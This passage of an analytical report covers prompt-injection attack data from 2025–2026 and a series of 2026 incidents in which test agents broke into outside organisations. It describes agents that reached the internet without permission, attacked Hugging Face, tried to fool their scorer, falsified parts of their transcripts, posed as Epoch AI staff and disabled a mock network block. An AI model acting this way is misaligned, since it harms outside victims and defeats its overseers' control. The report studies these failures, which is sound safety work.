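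The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had already seen attacks like EchoLeak in a dozen products. He blames the "lethal trifecta", his term for a combination that puts any system at risk: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out.

### The 2025 competition

EchoLeak was one flaw in one product. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a public competition, held in March and April 2025, that tested how often agents fail in general. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. They tried to make the agents break explicit rules in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping or handling medical records. They did not know which model they were attacking.

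They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour it faced. Hidden instructions worked far better than direct requests:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct request | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | 7.8% of sessions | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
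| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap was largest for prohibited actions.

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but the link was weak. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different failure rates. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally and o3-mini almost not at all.

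A second competition tested only hidden instructions, and also required that the agent's final answer not reveal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers were not running out of ideas.

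The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. At face value, capability explains about 10% of the differences in attack success (0.31² ≈ 0.10), about the same as for jailbreaks. The model's family and training seemed to matter more. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but no attack that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

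Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker usually has to guess both.

### How much newer models have improved

Anthropic stopped using the 2025 competition's attacks as a test because its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. It replaced them with 1,130 attacks from a new round of the second competition. In July 2026 it reported how often an attacker would succeed within 15 tries:

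| Model | Success within 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These figures come from a company reporting on its own products and its rivals', although outside organisations helped to build the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported a large improvement too. The share of hidden-instruction attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

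OpenAI's figure comes from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. But a model trained against GPT-Red may be better prepared for its attacks than for those of other attackers.

Training a model on more attacks can also leave it less well defended. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had supplied 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks then hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in up to 11. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of the same few tricks in different words. Forty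 tasks is a small test, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

Anthropic's browser tests show how much safeguards outside the model can add. Attackers had ten tries in each of 129 scenarios:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | With Anthropic's strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
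| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

One part of Mythos 5's safeguards flags suspicious text before the model acts on it, and the other blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Without these safeguards, Mythos 5 was about 30 times as easy to hijack as the less capable Sonnet 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic, though it also notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, up to about 2.3% of situations could still be vulnerable (with 95% confidence).

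Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. In Anthropic's coding tests, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but attackers who made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios succeeded at least once in 13 of them. The added check on incoming text cut that number to four. Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom get so many tries, and that each try increases their chance of being caught.

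Willison (2026) thinks training has made these attacks much harder. He discusses an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. He still advises against using agents where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that the next one will fail.

### What attackers have put on the web

Competitions show what skilled people can do when paid to try. Google looked for real attacks on the web by searching Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, but this mostly turned up articles about the subject. It then used its Gemini model to flag text that seemed out of place, and had people check the results.

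Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that many of the real prompt injections were pranks, helpful notes for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

A smaller group of pages contained malicious instructions, some to steal data and others to delete the user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google considered the file-deleting instructions unlikely to work, and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

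The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0), but one three-month rise is weak evidence of a yearly trend. Google gives no totals, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The scan left out most social media, and it could miss injections that avoid the usual phrases.

Later reports describe more serious attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Another security company, Forever Security, says it caught a live attack on a customer's computer before it did meaningful damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Both companies benefit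 from public concern about such attacks, but these cases still look more like crime than most of what Google found.

### Does the risk grow with autonomy?

There are good reasons to expect the threat from hidden instructions to grow. An agent that works all night reads more pages and emails than one that answers a few questions, so it encounters more hidden instructions. It usually has more permissions too, so each successful attack does more damage. Once agents can spend money, attackers also have more to gain. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated for similar reasons, and adds that attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

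Better training and narrower permissions work against this. In the invented example below, a company's agents start to read ten times as much and can lose ten times as much money per hijacking, while the models become 20 times as good at resisting:

| Situation | Attacks met per year | Share that succeed | Hijackings | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 4% | 4 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
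| More autonomy, better models | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| The same, and attackers triple their efforts | 3,000 | 0.2% | 6 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| The same, but a person approves large payments | 3,000 | 0.2% | 6 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

In the second row, hijackings halve but the loss grows fivefold. In the last row, limiting the agent's permissions by requiring approval cuts the loss by 90%, though the model is just as easy to fool. The same limits also help when agents overstep without an attacker.

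The simplest way to narrow permissions is to remove one part of Willison's trifecta. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails could have no way to send anything out. But this makes agents less useful, because people want them to read, decide and act without constant help. Cruder defences have a similar problem. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a filter that threw out suspicious documents stopped most attacks, but the agent finished only about 16% of its users' tasks.

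Even as agents become more autonomous, the risk may well fall for companies that use the most resistant models and limit what agents can do. It will probably rise for people who give a cheap model access to everything. Attackers don't need to know which agents are weak, because they can leave instructions on a public page and the weak agents that read it will follow them.

The evidence on prompt injection moderately supports the fourth ordering, in which adversarial risk matters throughout. Attackers succeeded against every model in both competitions, and capability alone gave little protection. The near-zero attack success rates for the best-defended agents in 2026 are evidence against this ordering, though most come from the developers' own tests. Prompt injection also weakly supports the third ordering, in which the same gains increase malicious use and accidents together, because the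 autonomy that makes an agent's own mistakes more dangerous also lets an attacker who hijacks it do more harm.

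## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. Nobody had told them to or tricked them into it, so this was an accident rather than a hijacking, in which an outsider tricks an agent into doing harm. By November, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had been involved in similar accidents.

The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from two accounts dated 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices reading what the agents had written. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

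### The test and the message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret value as proof. An unreleased research model, trained by OpenAI to be highly persistent, accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

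Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The trouble had started two months earlier, by OpenAI's own timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
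|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the notes and the internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks the software store offline, and staff find that agents had taken administrator control of it |
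| 7 July | After repairs, OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which is at most 3.5% of the agents if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

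But about 58% of the agents that used the board took part. Most of the board's users had gone looking for a way around an impossible task, so they were not a random sample. Still, the low overall rate may partly reflect how few agents found the board.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says the agents behind the attack were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents' main aim was to understand how the automated scorer worked.

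Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret value for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the value, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. That search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

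About 700 agents attacked a company to get past a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built. The simple cheat could therefore have worked.

The investigators' explanation is more convincing, since agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. It is also more worrying, because FAR.AI had warned that capable models might learn to get past the systems that check them. The agents looked for ways to falsify records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified parts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

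The agents also worked together in ways that OpenAI had not planned. One of them coordinated hundreds of others and handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest.

Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed out one agent that described the activity as malicious and took no part. This evidence does not fit the suggestion in an earlier Fortune (2026) article that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. It is consistent with a remark the article quoted from Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own review, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

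OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that no unexplained removal affected their conclusions. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Another commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access that the US transport safety board gets after a plane crash.

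### The damage and the response

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained some internal data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the network. They also used an account and an application belonging to customers of two other services. In one case they changed private code at Hugging Face, but the change never reached a product. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

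Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack. It wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many ended then. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while looking into an alert about other agents, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack.

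On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it, but it found another copy from the same family of models still running on 29 July.

Under OpenAI's longer-term changes, high-risk agents no longer get direct internet access and must run in more strongly isolated environments. Automated monitors check the models' written reasoning and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It is also training its models to cheat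 less and to avoid actions that could harm outsiders.

Researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### Other cases, from April to October 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the first of these accidents to attract wide attention, but some had happened earlier:

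| When | Whose agents | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models | Three organisations |
| May | Google's Gemini | Three companies |
| Reported in August | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | One company |
| Disclosed by mid-October | An OpenAI agent | An Australian government website |
| Disclosed on 15 October | Models from unnamed developers | Several Indian organisations |
| From 20 October | Agents that Trajectory Labs was testing | Epoch AI, which reports no loss of private data |
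| 25–30 October | A security researcher's agent | WorkOS, a company that sells login software |

Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Google's cases took longer to become public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported them in September, four months after they happened.

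Anthropic, Google and Meta all blamed the break-ins on misconfigured tests that had been left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta's model used a security flaw in an outside service and changed the affected company's internal systems. The testing firm Irregular had misconfigured that test. Irregular was also running the May evaluation in which Gemini broke into three companies, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), so the Google and Meta cases are not fully independent.

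Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations whose security controls, services or websites its models may have affected. Some of these cases were much milder than the one at Hugging Face, such as public wiki pages that had to be cleaned up after agents used them as message boards. Volunteers kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), although the link to OpenAI was believed but not yet confirmed at the time.

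The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised for the hacking of the Australian website. In the Indian cases, models under test read confidential records. The victims learned of the break-ins only because the AI companies reported them.

WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) reports that a researcher was testing an agent with ARTEX, a tool that runs cyberattacks largely by itself, when the agent got out of its test environment. The agent copied WorkOS customers' contact details and summaries of sales calls. WorkOS noticed the intrusion itself, but only after five days. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data.

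The Epoch AI case was the closest to a deliberate experiment. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. The model's built-in protections were on, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website. Epoch noticed and gave them a way to write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as its employees. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

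Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October, this time knowing that agents would have internet access. Trajectory Labs also ran tests with no network, in which agents tried to switch off a mock control that blocked their connection. They succeeded in all three complete runs. The company admitted failings in its procedures, and it suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, no private data was accessed. Epoch has not independently confirmed Trajectory Labs' statement that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

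These cases show that such accidents happen, but not how often. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that in a separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under those test conditions could plausibly be from about 4.5% to 14%. The rate in ordinary use could be very different.

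### How to classify the break-ins

Under the sorting rule, the break-ins are accidents because no person intended the harm. Some testers had told agents to attack something, but they meant the attacks to stay within the test.

The rule's other criterion is whether an opponent chose the situation to make the system fail. OpenAI had no such opponent and had not meant to include impossible tasks. Trajectory Labs is a harder case because it chose its task to find out whether the agents would misbehave. A tester looking for failures does much the same thing as an opponent, though with a better motive, so that case is arguably adversarial as well.

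It is less clear what kind of accidents they were. The companies may have been negligent, extreme tests may have put the agents in situations their training didn't cover, or developers may have lost control of a capable system on a small scale.

The break-ins can be read as negligence. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff could have investigated further in late May, stopped the test on 27 June, or kept it off after 5 July. When testing resumed, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know how much the agents had been communicating. WorkOS lists four gaps in its own defences, including a weak password and an internal tool that anyone on the internet could reach. Leaving a test connected to the internet by mistake is an ordinary human error.

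Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents much better than it explains why they tried to break in. Accidents caused by negligence alone should become rarer as companies learn from them. Trajectory Labs ran its tests three months after the Hugging Face attack and added new barriers after the first incident, but still failed to keep its agents away from the real site. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws.

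OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It says the message board put the models outside their typical training distribution, because they normally work together through a tool OpenAI provides.

OpenAI's own review weakens this explanation. It found that cheating and probing had increased during training and sometimes earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. Although the setting in July was unusual, the models had already learned to get around such obstacles.

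The combination also seems less rare than OpenAI suggests. TecnoAndroid reports that the agents at Trajectory Labs had an impossible task and orders to persist, and that they used a shared software store as a message board. So all three elements recurred together about three months later, apparently with another company's model. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks, such as fetching a file that a colleague has deleted.

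The Hugging Face attack was a small-scale loss of control under the broader definition, because OpenAI failed to stop the agents in time. It doesn't meet the stricter definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI regained control.

The breach also resembles the misalignment that worries Shah and colleagues, because training had sometimes rewarded cheating and the agents then planned around obstacles for days. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

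However, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and there is little sign that they had any goal beyond the test. A commenter on an essay from Planned Obsolescence suggested that a system trying very hard to finish its task finds it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. The essay itself, written by one of the investigators, takes a more alarmed view and calls the attack a major warning shot, perhaps "the last one we get". Both could be right, since a system can do serious damage while pursuing a narrow goal.

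The Hugging Face attack is best described as a small loss of control that negligence allowed to grow. The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta are harder to judge because the public accounts mostly don't show whether the models knew their targets were real companies. A model that took a real company for its practice target made a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, whereas recognising that the company was real and carrying on would be misalignment.

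### Whether the accident phase has begun

Within a few months, four leading developers, a small research company and a single researcher all had accidents in which AI agents broke into systems during tests. Most of the victims had no part in the tests, and in several cases the agents carried on for days. This roughly matches the predictions of people who expected loss of control to follow greater autonomy.

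Nearly all of it happened in tests, though, often with safeguards off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that its customers normally use made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. But customers also run far more agents. If the share of agents that joined the attack fell from 3.5% to 0.035%, a million equally difficult runs would still produce 350 attempts. Few real tasks are as likely as a hacking test to lead an agent to hack, so the true number should be much lower.

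The harm was also modest. The accounts describe copied data, altered systems and a lot of clean-up, but no stolen money or injuries. AI-assisted fraud has almost certainly caused larger losses, since the incident record includes hundreds of frauds, although nobody seems to have added up what the break-ins cost.

Deliberate attacks were also larger when the same tool was used. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that one group with links to China used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with confirmed activity inside nine. The accident with ARTEX affected only WorkOS and its customers' data.

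Closer scrutiny explains some of the apparent surge. Companies searched their old records after July, journalists asked more questions, and Google's break-ins from May became public only in September. The number of cases disclosed each month is a poor measure of how fast the accidents were increasing. The late disclosures also suggest that earlier accidents went unnoticed, especially as the Indian victims detected none of theirs.

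Who has access to a system seems to affect which risk appears first. OpenAI's research model was never available to the public, so a criminal would have had to steal it, and its first known serious harm was an accident. ARTEX was released online for anyone to download on 26 July, and attackers were using it by August, about two months before the accident at WorkOS. OpenAI expects attackers to copy the methods of its agent groups too, in which case malicious use would follow accidents for that capability.

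Loss of control had therefore begun to cause real harm by the middle of 2026, but it was not yet the risk that had done the most harm. Its rank by expected harm is much less certain, because that depends on what happens when more capable agents carry out such break-ins outside tests.

The break-ins moderately support the first ordering, in which malicious use comes before loss of control, because they came after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and mostly involved agents that ran for long periods with little supervision. They also moderately support the second ordering for the newest capabilities, because the accident at OpenAI came before criminals had comparable models. ARTEX weakly supports the third, since one tool produced both deliberate attacks and an accident within three months.
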